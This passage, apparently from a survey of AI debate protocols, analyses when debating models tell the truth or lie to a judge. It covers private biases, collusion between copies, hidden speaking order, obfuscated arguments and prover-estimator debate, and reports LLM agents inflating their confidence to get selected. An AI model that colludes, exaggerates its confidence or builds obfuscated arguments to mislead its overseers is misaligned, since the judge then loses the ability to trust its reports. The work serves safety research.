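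The main condition is that the user's utility lies close to the convex hull of the models' utilities, which is the set of all their weighted averages. No single model's utility has to be close to the user's. Formally, there must be nonnegative weights w₁, w₂ and so on that add up to 1, such that the weighted average of the models' utilities, plus a constant, differs from the user's utility by at most m for every action and every state of the world.

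One of the paper's examples is a doctor advised by models whose sponsors sell drugs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each patient is equally likely to need drug A or drug B. Each of two models gets 1 when the patient receives the right drug, plus a bonus of 1.5 when the patient receives its own sponsor's drug. Exactly one model gets the bonus for each patient, so the average of the two utilities is the doctor's utility plus a constant 0.75, and m is zero.

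If the model sponsored by the maker of A were the only one available, it could recommend A to every patient. Its average payoff would be 0.5 + 1.5 = 2, compared with 1.75 for honest advice. The doctor could do no better than follow the recommendation, and half the patients would get the wrong drug.

With both models, this can't be an equilibrium. If either model told the doctor everything, the doctor would always choose correctly and each model would get 1.75. If the doctor chose correctly with probability q below 1, the two models would together get 2q + 1.5, which is less than 3.5, so at least one would get less than 1.75 and would gain by switching to full honesty. So in every equilibrium the doctor always chooses correctly.

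Collina and colleagues prove three results from this idea. The first generalises the doctor's case. If a single perfectly aligned model could teach the user her best action, her utility in every equilibrium is within 2m of what that model would give her. The proof relies on the user reacting to what she learns and not to who told her, so it doesn't matter which model switches to honesty.

The second result covers conversations that teach the user only roughly how good each action is. A small difference in her estimates could then change her choice completely. To make her choices change gradually instead, she commits to reporting her beliefs honestly and to quantal response, choosing better actions more often but not always. The result also assumes that her information and the models' are substitutes, meaning that learning one makes the other less useful.

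The guarantee in this case is weak for conversations of realistic length. Even with two possible actions and m equal to zero, the paper's formula requires more than 10²⁷ rounds to guarantee that the user loses less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst-case bound, so the user may do much better in shorter conversations, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

The third result is for a different setup, in which the user evaluates all the models and then works only with the one that gives her the highest expected utility. In every equilibrium, she again gets within 2m of what a perfectly aligned model would offer, without further assumptions about how much she can learn from conversation. If she were getting less, any provider could attract her by offering the aligned model's conversation rule, and the condition on utilities implies that at least one would want to.

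These results depend heavily on the form of the game. Two debaters with an ε of 0.1 and a third with −0.1 satisfy the condition, apart from a difference of scale that the first and third results allow. Their shares of the reward add up to 1, so their utilities sum to a constant, plus 0.1 when the judge is right. Yet all three lied in the answer-commitment model. The judge in that model counts evidence without accounting for who selected it, so a truthful debater could be outvoted.

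### How plausible is the balance?

The condition holds if developers aim at the user's utility and miss it independently in random directions, because the errors then average out. By the paper's formula, a user with ten possible actions and ten possible states needs 415 models to be 95% certain that the average is within 0.1 of her own utility for every action and state. If the models share an error because their developers used similar data or methods, adding more models doesn't remove it.

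Collina and colleagues tested the condition by asking GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to score 1,000 ethical scenarios with a standard prompt and with 100 rewordings of it. They treated the standard prompt's scores as the user's utility and each rewording's scores as those of an imperfectly aligned model. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single model. When they used people's average film ratings as the user's utility, the reduction was about 71%. An unweighted average did poorly, and for films it was worse than the best single model, so the weights mattered. In survey data on political and social opinions, combinations of nine language models matched individual people better than any single model did.

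This supports the idea that a good combination often exists. But the experiments measured average error, while m in the theorems limits the error for every action and state. This difference matters because a model may be able to exploit even one badly misjudged action.

In a separate test, the researchers computed equilibria of small games in which a user chose the best of up to six models. Her utility never fell below the theoretical bound and was often well above it. Adding a second model improved her utility significantly in most of the games.

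### Rewards for revealing an aim

A designer who doesn't know an AI system's aims could try rewarding it for revealing them. Bergemann and colleagues study such rewards using mechanism design, the branch of economics about choosing the rules of a game. In their model, an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one, just as a debater can withhold an argument it has but can't present one it lacks.

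This asymmetry sometimes makes an evaluation very informative. If more capable systems are less biased, the designer can offer more freedom to systems that prove their ability. In Bergemann and colleagues' example, the designer then does as well as if it knew every system's type. But if more capable systems are more biased, they gain by pretending to be less capable, and the designer does best to ignore the evaluation and give every system the same permissions.

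When there are several agents, the designer can also use their beliefs about one another. In an invented example, a debater with a positive ε thinks there is an 80% chance that its rival's ε is also positive, while a debater with a negative ε thinks the chance is 40%. The designer asks each debater for its type and pays it according to how well the probability held by that type predicts the rival's report. If the payment is 1 minus the squared error of the prediction, a debater that misstates its type loses (0.8 − 0.4)² = 0.16 on average, assuming the rival is honest. Multiplying the payments by ten raises this loss to 1.6, far more than a small ε could be worth.

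Bergemann and colleagues show that such payments can bring about any outcome when agents of different types hold different beliefs about one another. They treat this as a benchmark and assume that rewards cost nothing and have no upper limit. The method fails in the three-debater model above, where types are independent and every debater believes that a rival has a positive ε with the same probability p, so both possible reports imply the same forecast and earn the same payment.

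The designer can also make each agent's reward depend on what another agent does. In a different example from the paper, this reveals the agents' biases and comes close to the best possible outcome, provided the designer knows how the biases are related and only a few numbers are missing.

### Audited pivot scoring

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies payments of this kind to language models. Each agent proposes an item, such as a document that may answer a query, and reports how confident it is that the item is relevant. A coordinator selects the items with the highest reported confidence. Agents benefit when their items are selected, so they have a reason to exaggerate their confidence.

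The usual remedy is a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster the highest expected reward for reporting its true belief. It isn't enough here because a small exaggeration barely lowers that reward but can gain the agent the whole benefit of selection. Suppose an agent is 60% confident but needs to report 65% to be selected, and selection is worth 0.1 to it. With the squared-error score, exaggerating lowers its expected reward by only 0.05² = 0.0025.

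Audited pivot scoring therefore subtracts the benefit of being selected from an agent's payment. It credits a selected agent if an audit finds its item relevant, and charges it for the value the other agents lose because it was selected. It also adds a proper score, which gives an agent a reason to report its exact belief even when a small change in the report wouldn't affect the selection.

Suppose there is one place, an agent believes its item is relevant with probability 60%, and a rival has reported 70%. If the agent claims 80%, it gets the place and an expected credit of 0.6 but loses 0.7 for displacing the rival, a net loss of 0.1. If the rival had reported 50%, the agent would get the place by reporting honestly and gain 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. This deduction works like the price in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid.

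The coordinator needs to audit only a random sample of the items. If it checks a tenth of them and multiplies the resulting payments by ten, the expected payments stay the same, although individual payments vary far more. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an agent's only best response is to report its true belief, whatever the others report.

In their experiments, language models that were told they would benefit from being selected raised their reported confidence by an average of 21.8 percentage points, compared with a neutral request. Adding a proper score reduced the average increase to 7 points, but 51.6% of the agents that could gain a place by exaggerating still exaggerated. The researchers then gave the models a tool that showed the expected payoff of each possible report. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error in reports was 0.325 under the proper score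 alone and 0.014 under audited pivot scoring.

A simpler scheme did slightly better on this measure. It also cancels the benefit of selection and pays a proper score, but doesn't charge agents for displacing others. Its average error was 0.007, and it selected the same items as it would have under honest reports in 92.5% of cases, compared with 85.5% for audited pivot scoring. Audited pivot scoring did better when agents estimated their payoffs inaccurately. In simulations with moderate errors, it cut the share of reports that changed the selection from 18.6% to 11.2%.

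Both schemes are poorly suited to hidden aims because the coordinator must know exactly how much an agent gains from being selected in order to subtract it. When Zhou and colleagues introduced a 5% error into this figure, audited pivot scoring made the honest selection only 46.5% of the time, and the simpler scheme did so about 15% of the time. A debater's private ε is this kind of benefit, and the designer cannot see or subtract it. The method also needs audits that reveal the right answer, and it does not protect against collusion between agents.

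### When both debaters gain from a mistake

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training debaters by self-play, with zero-sum rewards meant to rule out collusion. Both debaters are then instances of one agent, as *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the method, but a copy trained only to win has nothing to gain by helping its opponent.

Debaters with perfectly opposed aims can still cooperate if they hold different beliefs. Suppose neither debater has read a certain report, and each thinks it probably supports the other side. Both would then prefer to leave it unread. Copies with the same information should rarely disagree in this way, which is another reason to favour self-play.

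However, this defence concerns only the rewards, and a debater's utility may include other things. In the two-move debate, Bob would let Alice's lie stand if he gained an extra 0.5 from a false verdict. Suppose Alice gains the same bonus and thinks that Bob has it with probability b. If she tells the truth, Bob agrees and she gets 0.5. If she lies, she gets 1 when Bob has the bonus. When he doesn't, he challenges her and her expected payoff is 0.3, because she wins 20% of the time and then also gets her bonus. She therefore does better by lying if b is above 2/7, or about 29%.

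If training leaves one debater in ten with the bonus, and Alice and Bob come from independent training runs, b is 10%, so Alice tells the truth even when she has the bonus. If Bob is her copy and she knows it, he has the bonus whenever she does, so when she has it, she lies and he agrees. Using copies would then raise the share of false verdicts from zero to 10%, even though the bonus is no more common. Copies also produce more false verdicts in the case of the three debaters with private aims. When p is 0.8, independent debaters always tell the truth, but copies that recognise each other are right only 80% of the time.

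The rewards in training still discourage such aims, because a copy of Bob that challenges lies wins more often than one that lets them pass. This is true only if lies come up in training and the judge usually recognises a good challenge.

Two debaters who both want to deceive the judge also won't necessarily collude. In the answer-commitment model with a positive λ and an ε of −0.1, both debaters told the truth because the second would have exposed a lie.

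That reasoning applies to a single debate. If the same two debaters meet repeatedly and remember what happened, they could both lie until one of them exposes the other, and tell the truth from then on. The second debater would gain 0.4 once by exposing a lie (0.9 instead of 0.5), but would lose 0.1 in every later debate (0.4 instead of 0.5). If each debate is followed by another with probability d, the expected loss is 0.1 × d/(1 − d). When d is 80% or more, this loss is at least 0.4, so the two can keep lying indefinitely. This calculation extends Sornwanee's model and assumes that the debaters care about future debates as much as the present one. A designer can prevent this by erasing the debaters' memories between debates or by changing their opponents without telling them.

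## Debaters who do not know the order of speaking

The three debaters with private aims didn't know what the others wanted, but each knew its place in the order and how many would speak after it. A protocol can hide these facts too, by drawing the order by lot, concealing earlier answers or letting the judge stop the debate without warning. The effect on the judge's accuracy depends on which of these facts the debaters don't know.

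### Four kinds of ignorance

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol answer in turn but don't know the order. A game tree represents this by starting with a chance move that selects one of the six possible orders, like the move Harsanyi used to assign types. The information sets then depend on what each debater can see.

| What Alice doesn't know | What chance decides | Nodes that share an information set |
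|---|---|---|
| Her own position | The order | Alice is second; Alice is third |
| Who speaks next | The order | Bob comes next; Carol comes next |
| Whether anyone follows | The length of the debate | Alice is last; someone speaks after her |
| What others said before | Nothing | Bob told the truth; Bob lied |

A debater that reads the whole transcript can work out its own position by counting the answers, but it may not know who speaks next or whether the debate is about to end. The protocol usually has to hide part of the transcript to hide a debater's position.

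A game tree needs a definite order of moves along every path, so the chance move comes first. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022), in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*, start from information instead. For each decision, they specify which chance events and which actions by others the decision maker can distinguish. This information may imply the order. For example, if Alice knows what Bob did and Bob knows nothing about Alice's action, Bob must have moved first.

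Three debaters who see none of the earlier answers are in effect moving simultaneously, whatever order they speak in. They have one equilibrium in which all tell the truth and another in which all lie, as in the simultaneous version of the answer-commitment model.

Knowing the order might still influence which equilibrium debaters reach. Rapoport (1997) discusses a game in which two players get nothing unless they coordinate on one of two outcomes. One outcome gives the first player 5 and the second player 1, and the other reverses these payoffs. Rapoport argues that players who know the order will use it to coordinate, even if the second can't see what the first did. Debaters who know the order but not each other's answers might similarly all give the answer that the first speaker is known to prefer.

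### A random order with known aims

Suppose two of the three debaters have a positive ε, the third has a negative one, and everyone knows each debater's sign. A lottery sets the order. Each debater sees who has spoken and what they answered, but is not told who will speak next. This version and the others below extend Sornwanee's model and are not in the paper.

The second speaker can infer who will speak last. If the last speaker has a positive ε, it will choose the truth if the first two disagree, so the second speaker does best to tell the truth whatever the first has said. If the last speaker has a negative ε, the second does best to lie. The truth therefore wins exactly when one of the two debaters with a positive ε speaks last, which happens with probability 2/3.

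The first speaker may have to guess. If it has a positive ε, the other two have opposite aims, and each is equally likely to speak last. The first speaker's answer then doesn't affect the verdict. Whichever answer it picks, it gets one third of the reward half the time, and otherwise it ends up alone and gets nothing. As a result, one debate in three ends in disagreement, which never happens if all three know the order.

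When aims are private and p, the probability of a positive ε, is between 1/3 and 2/3, the first speaker's ε decides the verdict instead. Drawing the order by lot has no effect in that case, because the debaters have no information that distinguishes one rival from another and so would learn nothing useful from knowing who speaks next.

When aims are public, the second speaker's calculation depends on knowing who has already spoken. Suppose the protocol shows the answers but hides who gave them, and ε is close to zero. The debater with the negative ε knows that both rivals have a positive ε. If it speaks second, it expects the last speaker to choose the truth if the first two answers differ, so it tells the truth.

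When a debater with a positive ε speaks second, after a true answer that either rival could have given, it cannot tell which aim the last speaker has, and both are equally likely. Lying would earn half the reward half the time, an expected 1/4, while also giving the true answer earns 1/3, so the debater tells the truth.

If the first answer is false, the second speaker can reasonably suspect that it came from the debater with the negative ε, which has more reason to lie. In that case the last speaker must have a positive ε, so the second speaker earns 1/2 by telling the truth and only 1/3 by joining the lie. The first speaker therefore gains nothing by lying, and there is an equilibrium in which all three tell the truth in every debate.

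The same argument works in reverse when two of the three have a negative ε.

| Aims of the three debaters | Truth wins with names shown | Truth wins with names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two positive, one negative | 67% | 100% |
| One positive, two negative | 33% | 0% |

Removing the names shifts the last speaker's special influence to the majority, which may want the judge to be wrong.

### A debate that may end early

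Now suppose everyone knows the order but not the length. With probability q, the debate ends after two debaters have committed to answers, and otherwise a third joins. λ is positive, so the truth wins an even split. Every ε is negative but very close to zero, and everyone knows this. The truth would win with exactly two debaters, and the falsehood would win with exactly three.

If there is a third debater, it joins the first two when they agree and chooses the falsehood when they don't. The second speaker can therefore calculate its expected share of the reward.

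| First debater's answer | Second's expected share for the truth | Second's expected share for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | q/2 + (1 − q)/3 | (1 − q)/2 |
| Falsehood | q | q/2 + (1 − q)/3 |

A debater who joins a true answer earns half the reward if the debate ends there and a third if it continues. Opposing the answer earns nothing if the debate ends, because the true answer wins a tie, and half the reward if the third debater speaks. If q is the probability that the debate ends, joining is better when q/2 > (1 − q)/6, or q > 1/4.

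After a false answer, the second speaker gets the whole reward for exposing the lie if the debate ends there, and nothing if it continues. Exposing the lie is better if q/2 > (1 − q)/3, which simplifies to q > 2/5.

When q is below 1/4, the second debater lies whatever the first does, and the first does better by lying too. Between 1/4 and 2/5, the second copies the first. The first then expects the same share for either answer, so it lies because its ε is negative. Above 2/5, the second tells the truth whatever the first does, and the first also tells the truth. The truth wins every debate if q is above 2/5 and none if it is below. With an ε of −0.1, this threshold rises to about 0.45.

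If the debaters knew the length in advance, the judge would be right with probability q. Hiding the length from them raises the judge's accuracy from 50% to 100% when q is 0.5, but lowers it from 30% to zero when q is 0.3.

In this model, the chance that nobody will follow makes the second debater more willing to be honest, because a third debater would help a lie to win. It had the opposite effect on Alice in the two-move debate at the start, because Bob would have exposed her lie if he had replied.

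### When the judge decides when to stop

Some protocols leave the number of rounds open. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), the debaters and the judge are all language models. On each of its turns, the judge can end the debate or ask for more, up to a maximum number of rounds. Its instructions are to finish in as few rounds as it can without losing much accuracy, and to explain what information is missing if it continues.

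A judge like this would probably be more likely to stop when the debaters agree than when they disagree. Let a be the probability that the answer-commitment debate ends after the first two debaters agree, and d the probability that it ends after they disagree. Repeating the calculation above shows that the truth wins only if d is greater than 1/3 + a/6.

If the judge always stops after agreement, d must therefore be above 1/2. When the judge always continues after disagreement, d is zero and all the debaters lie, because anyone who exposes a lie is certain to face a third debater who sides with the liar. The debaters stay honest only when the debate might end while they disagree, and this seemingly sensible rule removes that chance.

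### Private aims and an unknown ending together

No published model of debate appears to combine sequential moves, private utilities and an unknown order of speaking. The closest work on unknown order is in economics. For example, *Sequential games under positional uncertainty* (Gibson, 2019) studies investors and competing firms that don't know their place in a sequence.

The last two extensions of the answer-commitment model can be combined, however. Suppose each debater's ε is very small and positive with probability p, and only that debater knows its sign. As before, λ is positive and the debate ends after two debaters with probability q, whatever they answered. After a split, a third debater now chooses the truth with probability p.

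The second speaker joins a true answer if p + q/(1 − q) is greater than 1/3, and opposes a false one if the sum is greater than 2/3. Here p is the probability that a rival prefers the truth, and q/(1 − q) is the odds that the debate ends early. All the debaters lie if the sum is below 1/3, and all tell the truth if it is above 2/3. In between, later debaters copy the first, so the truth wins with probability p.

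This table shows how often the judge is right.

| p | q = 0 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.2 | q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When p is 0.5 and the truth is easier to support, a 20% chance of ending after two debaters is enough to make the judge right every time. If λ is negative, the falsehood wins an even split, so the chance of an early ending must be subtracted from p instead of added, and the same 20% chance makes the judge wrong every time.

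### Cooperation among players who don't know their place

Economists have studied unknown positions mainly as a way to sustain cooperation. Nishihara (1997) showed in *A resolution of N-person prisoners' dilemma* that players can cooperate in a many-player prisoner's dilemma if they move one after another in a random order that they do not fully know. Gallice and Monzón (2018) explain in *Cooperation in Social Dilemmas through Position Uncertainty* that this result requires a planner who tells everyone as soon as someone defects. They show that cooperation is also possible without a planner if players see what their immediate predecessors did.

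In the main example, n players decide in turn whether to put one unit of money into a common fund. After everyone has decided, the fund grows by a factor of r, and all the players share it equally, including those who paid nothing. Since r is greater than 1 but less than n, the group does best if everyone pays, but each player would rather keep the money.

With ten players and an r of 2.5, each unit contributed returns 0.25 to every player. If everyone contributes, each player has a net gain of 1.5. A player who knows it is last can keep its unit and gain 0.25 × 9 = 2.25 from the others' contributions. The ninth player expects this and keeps its unit too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier player, so no one contributes.

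Now suppose the order is random, and each player sees only what the player just before it did. Everyone plans to pay unless the player before them kept its unit. A player who sees a payment could be anywhere from second to tenth, with an average of five players before it. If it keeps its unit, everyone after it does the same, so it expects to gain 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. If it pays, it gains 1.5, because everyone after it also pays.

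Gallice and Monzón prove that full cooperation is an equilibrium if r is at least 2(1 + (m − 1)/(n − m + 1)), where r is the multiplier on contributions, n is the number of players and m is the number of predecessors each player can see. Below that level, nobody contributes in any equilibrium. With ten players, r must be at least 2 if each sees one predecessor and about 3.3 if each sees five. A player who sees five contributions knows it is in the second half of the sequence and so has fewer successors to influence.

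Players can cooperate even if they know something about their positions. Suppose each of the ten players sees two predecessors and gets a hint about its position. By the paper's formula, cooperation requires an r of at least 2.2 if the hint is uninformative, 3.6 if it is right half the time and 7.6 if it is right nine times out of ten. A player whose hint points to the last position is the hardest to persuade to cooperate.

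These results depend on the players being able to gain something together, which two debaters who care only about winning cannot do. In the answer-commitment model, the winners share a fixed reward, so the debaters' only common interest is whether the judge is right. If every ε is negative, they cooperate by deceiving the judge.

### Four debaters who see one answer each

Hiding positions can make this kind of cooperation possible. Suppose, for example, that there are four debaters, λ is positive, and every ε is −0.06. If the debaters know their positions and see all the earlier answers, all four tell the truth, as Sornwanee's theorem for even numbers of debaters predicts. Now suppose instead that the order is random and each debater sees only the answer just before its own. The first debater sees no answer, so it knows it is first.

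Suppose the first debater lies and the others copy whatever answer they see. A debater who sees a lie could be second, third or fourth. It gets a quarter of the reward by lying too. If it tells the truth instead, everyone after it will copy that answer.

| Debater's actual position | Payoff for lying | Payoff for telling the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.25 | 0.273 |
| Third | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Fourth | 0.25 | 0 |
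| Average | 0.25 | 0.238 |

A debater who knew it was second or third would expose the lie. If it doesn't know its position, it has to consider that it may be last, when the lie already has three supporters. On average it does slightly better by joining the lie, so unanimous lying is an equilibrium.

This equilibrium requires an ε below about −0.042, and there is another in which everyone tells the truth whatever they see. Debaters who don't know their positions may therefore still be truthful, but this is no longer guaranteed. With λ negative and an ε of 0.06, hiding the positions helps the judge, because debaters who know the order would all lie, while those who don't could settle on telling the truth.

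Nishihara's information structure is less natural for a debate, since it reveals defections but not how many players have already cooperated. *On the Resolution of Social Dilemmas* (Nishihara, 2012) points out that in some real dilemmas people can observe only the harmful actions. A debate would have this structure if each debater could read earlier objections but couldn't see who had agreed. If the debaters were colluding to deceive the judge, an objection would be a defection, and the protocol would help them by reporting it to everyone.

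### Learning from earlier speakers

In another line of research, the players don't know the right answer and try to learn it from one another. *Observational learning with position uncertainty* (Monzón and Rapp, 2014) studies people who choose in turn between two technologies, one of which is better for everyone. Each person gets a private clue about which is better and sees some earlier choices, but may not know when those choices were made or how many people have already chosen.

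In this model, people can still learn from earlier choices when they do not know their position in the order. If private clues can be arbitrarily strong, the probability that a randomly selected person chooses the better technology approaches one as the number of people grows. If the strength of the clues is limited, people still do at least as well, on average, as someone who has the strongest possible clue and nobody to copy. The proof relies on people being able to copy an earlier choice and improve on it when their own clue is strong enough. In a simple case where each person sees only the previous choice, learning is only slightly slower than when positions are known.

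Not knowing their position can still harm an individual. In one of Monzón and Rapp's examples, people in a long line each see the choice just before their own. Everyone knows their position except the second person and the last, who can't tell which of the two they are. The last person sees a choice that is almost certainly right, but can't rule out that it came from the first person, who often makes mistakes. The last person therefore relies too much on a private clue and is wrong more often than the person just before them.

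Little of this applies to debaters who already know the truth. Monzón and Rapp also assume that each person's payoff depends only on their own choice and the facts, whereas a debater's share of the reward depends on how many others give the same answer. Their result better fits a panel of judges who each see a few earlier verdicts and want only to be right. Not knowing the order would do little harm there.

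One difficulty they describe does apply to debate, which is that backward induction no longer works when players don't know their positions. If positions are known, the third player's strategy can't affect the first player's payoff in their setting. If positions are unknown, either of two players might come first, so each has to consider the other's strategy. There can then be several equilibria, as with the four debaters who see one answer each.

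### Hiding or shuffling the order as a design choice

Shuffling the order is safer than fixing it. If one of three debaters has a negative ε and a fixed order always puts it last, the judge is wrong every time. Shuffling reduces this to one debate in three. A designer who knew which debater had the negative ε could do better by never letting it speak last, but would then have little reason to include it.

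Hiding the order from the debaters is riskier. In these examples, it often replaces a verdict that is sometimes right with one that is always right or always wrong. Removing names helps when most debaters prefer a correct verdict, and an uncertain ending helps when the truth is easier to support. A designer who isn't sure whether these conditions hold could make the verdict less accurate and might not notice, since debaters who all lie look just like debaters who all tell the truth.

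Hiding earlier statements has a more direct drawback, because a debater can't refute an argument it hasn't seen, as in the debate about the two-volume inquiry. When a reply mentions an earlier argument, later readers can also tell that its author wasn't first, so it is hard to keep positions secret in a protocol that allows real replies.

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey of systems in which several language models debate, classifies 42.4% of their protocols as sequential. According to the survey, simultaneous protocols reduce bias from the order of speaking, but someone must then reconcile conflicting or redundant answers. Other protocols alternate between sequential and simultaneous moves. For instance, debaters could commit to answers without seeing one another's and then argue in turn. This keeps the right of reply, but with three debaters it also brings back the equilibrium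 in which all of them lie.

Random order may be more useful in training, where it determines who changes strategy next rather than who speaks next. In best-response dynamics, players take turns switching to whatever strategy is best against the others' current ones. *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games* (Heinrich, Jang and Mungo, 2023) examines when this process reaches a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. It reaches one in a vanishingly small share of large games if players update in a fixed rotation, but in almost all large games that have such an equilibrium if the next player to update is chosen at random. The result covers games with randomly generated payoffs, which real debates may not resemble.

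A designer can avoid much of the problem by making honesty a dominant strategy, because a debater then has no reason to work out who speaks next or what that speaker wants. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that honesty is dominant in its two-player protocol, on each individual question. An earlier protocol guaranteed only that, for each dishonest strategy, some other strategy could defeat it, and finding that strategy could require detailed knowledge of the opponent.

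## Protocols that make honesty the winning strategy

Designers of debate protocols split the goal of making honesty win into two conditions. Suppose Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it. A protocol is complete if an honest Alice can get the judge to accept a true claim with high probability, whatever Bob does. It is sound if an honest Bob can keep the judge's probability of accepting a false claim low, whatever Alice does.

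*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* requires the first probability to be above one half and the second below it. Any fixed gap between them is enough, because the judge can repeat the debate and follow the majority result. For example, if the honest side wins 70% of single debates, it has about a 97% chance of winning most of 21 debates.

The 2018 theorem meets both conditions, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computation. Real debaters have limits, and a liar can exploit them.

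### Arguments that cost too much to refute

In the debate about counting primes, Alice lost because Bob could tell which half she had miscounted. Suppose instead that the question is whether a certain 617-digit number has any factors besides 1 and itself. A quick test shows both debaters that it does, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. Alice claims there are none. She splits the possible factors into two ranges and says that neither contains one. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which. If he guesses, she splits the range he chose in the same way. After a thousand or more splits, he will almost certainly have arrived at a number that is not a factor, and Alice wins.

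In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know there is a flaw, but neither can find it with reasonable effort. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that such arguments had come up in experiments with human debaters and judges. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every physics question they were studying.

A liar can build a misleading argument without knowing where its flaws are. The liar picks a subclaim that would probably be true if the liar's answer were right, but has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The liar argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the argument probably contains several substantial falsehoods mixed with true statements.

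The judge can't reject all long arguments, because honest ones can be as long as dishonest ones. Whether or not the argument is honest, one debater says it is probably sound, the other says there is probably a mistake somewhere, and almost every step the judge checks is correct. Liars win if the judge accepts every argument in which nobody finds a mistake, and honest debaters lose if the judge rejects all such arguments.

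Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong. That is possible if the argument is small, or if it is robust enough to remain correct unless it has many flaws. Later protocols rely on one of these two conditions.

### Writing out the whole argument

The 2023 doubly-efficient debate protocol requires Alice to write out her entire argument in steps that a human could check. Bob reads every step, so Alice can't hide a flaw behind a question too hard for him to answer. He points to a mistake, and the judge looks only at the disputed step.

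The name refers to the effort of both the honest debater and the judge. For a problem that takes T steps to solve, the honest debater in the basic version of the protocol does work proportional to about T log T. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. A language model could therefore draft a long contract and justify every passage, while a human judged only a few sentences. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation.

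However, the full argument may be impossible to produce. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system may reach an answer through a short chain of reasoning that only an AI can judge, while the version a human could judge is far too long to write down. For instance, a programming system would have to explain how and why every piece of its code works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance.

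### Asking for probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a protocol that avoids writing everything out by changing Bob's task. Bob only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true, rather than find the false one. Alice must then show that he has misjudged a particular subclaim.

1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Alice receives a small reward in proportion to the probability he gave her answer.
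2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The protocol works out what these probabilities imply for the original claim and compares the result with Bob's earlier figure. On average, Alice gains the difference if it lies in the direction she named, and loses it if it lies in the other direction.
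5. Alice chooses a subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 to 4 for it.
6. At the lowest level, the judge decides whether the claim is true, and the difference between this verdict and Bob's probability determines the final payment.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The payments grow from round to round, so that early losses can't outweigh a later success.

Suppose Alice defends a false claim with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This implies that the original claim is false, as he said at the start, so Alice gains nothing by comparing the two answers. She then has to pick a subclaim, to which Bob gave a 90% probability of being true. If she says this probability is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, which averages to zero.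 Her average is also zero if she says it is too high.

An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is never more than ρ times as likely to be wrong as its most doubtful subclaim. Suppose a drug counts as effective if more than half of 60 papers support it, and 40 do. The conclusion is wrong only if at least ten of those 40 papers don't really support it. If exactly ten don't, and each of the 40 is equally likely to be one of them, the conclusion is 100% likely to be wrong and each paper is 25% likely to be wrong, so ρ is 4.

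Suppose Bob wrongly says that the drug has only a 20% chance of being effective. If ρ is 4 and there is one level of subclaims, Alice's first reward is at most 1/16, the differences in the next round are multiplied by 1/4, and the final difference is multiplied by 1.

| Bob's probability that the drug works | His probabilities for the papers | Alice's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Accurate | 0.0625 |
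| 20% | Accurate | 0.2125 |
| 20% | Consistent with 20% | At least 0.2125 |

If Bob describes the papers accurately, he contradicts his first statement, and Alice gains a quarter of 0.8. If he stays consistent, he must, because of stability, misjudge at least one paper by 0.2 or more. Alice picks that paper, and the judge confirms the error. Either way, Bob would have done better to tell the truth. These figures are invented but follow the paper's payment rule.

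If only 31 of the 60 papers support the drug, a single error would overturn the conclusion. Bob can then say that exactly one of the 31 is wrong, just as he did with the obfuscated argument, and Alice can gain very little by correcting him. She loses despite being right. The protocol can't distinguish fragile true arguments from obfuscated false ones, so it rejects both.

### What the estimator guarantees

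The main guarantee requires that Alice have a strategy that answers every question in her breakdown correctly, which the paper calls provability, and that her breakdown be stable. Let d be the number of levels and δ a small number. Suppose each condition fails for at most a fraction δ/ρ^(d+1) of questions, and both debaters come within δ/ρ^(d+1) of their best possible payoffs. Then Alice answers less than a fraction 5δ of the questions wrongly in every Stackelberg equilibrium where she is the leader.

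The five is the sum of the possible losses: one δ from each of the two conditions, one from Bob's imperfect estimates, and two from the debaters' imperfect play. For an error below 5% with ρ at 4 and three levels, δ is 0.01. The resulting requirements are much stricter than 5%. Each condition can fail for at most 0.004% of questions, and the debaters must come within 0.00004 of their best payoffs in a game whose last round alone can be worth 1.

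Alice has to be the leader because the proof constructs Bob's strategy for a particular Alice. The construction starts with uninformative probabilities, finds a way Alice could distinguish them from the truth, corrects them, and repeats until she no longer can. The corrections use the true answers, so nobody could carry out the procedure in practice. The proof shows only that a suitable Bob exists and needs moderately more computation than Alice. His size limit also includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion for ten subclaims.

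The guarantee holds on average over questions, so Alice can still be wrong about any particular one. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which had defined stability using conditional probabilities of the subclaims.

### Checking a random piece of evidence

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* handles the same stable arguments with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and gives an answer to each. Bob can win immediately by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with Alice's answer to it.

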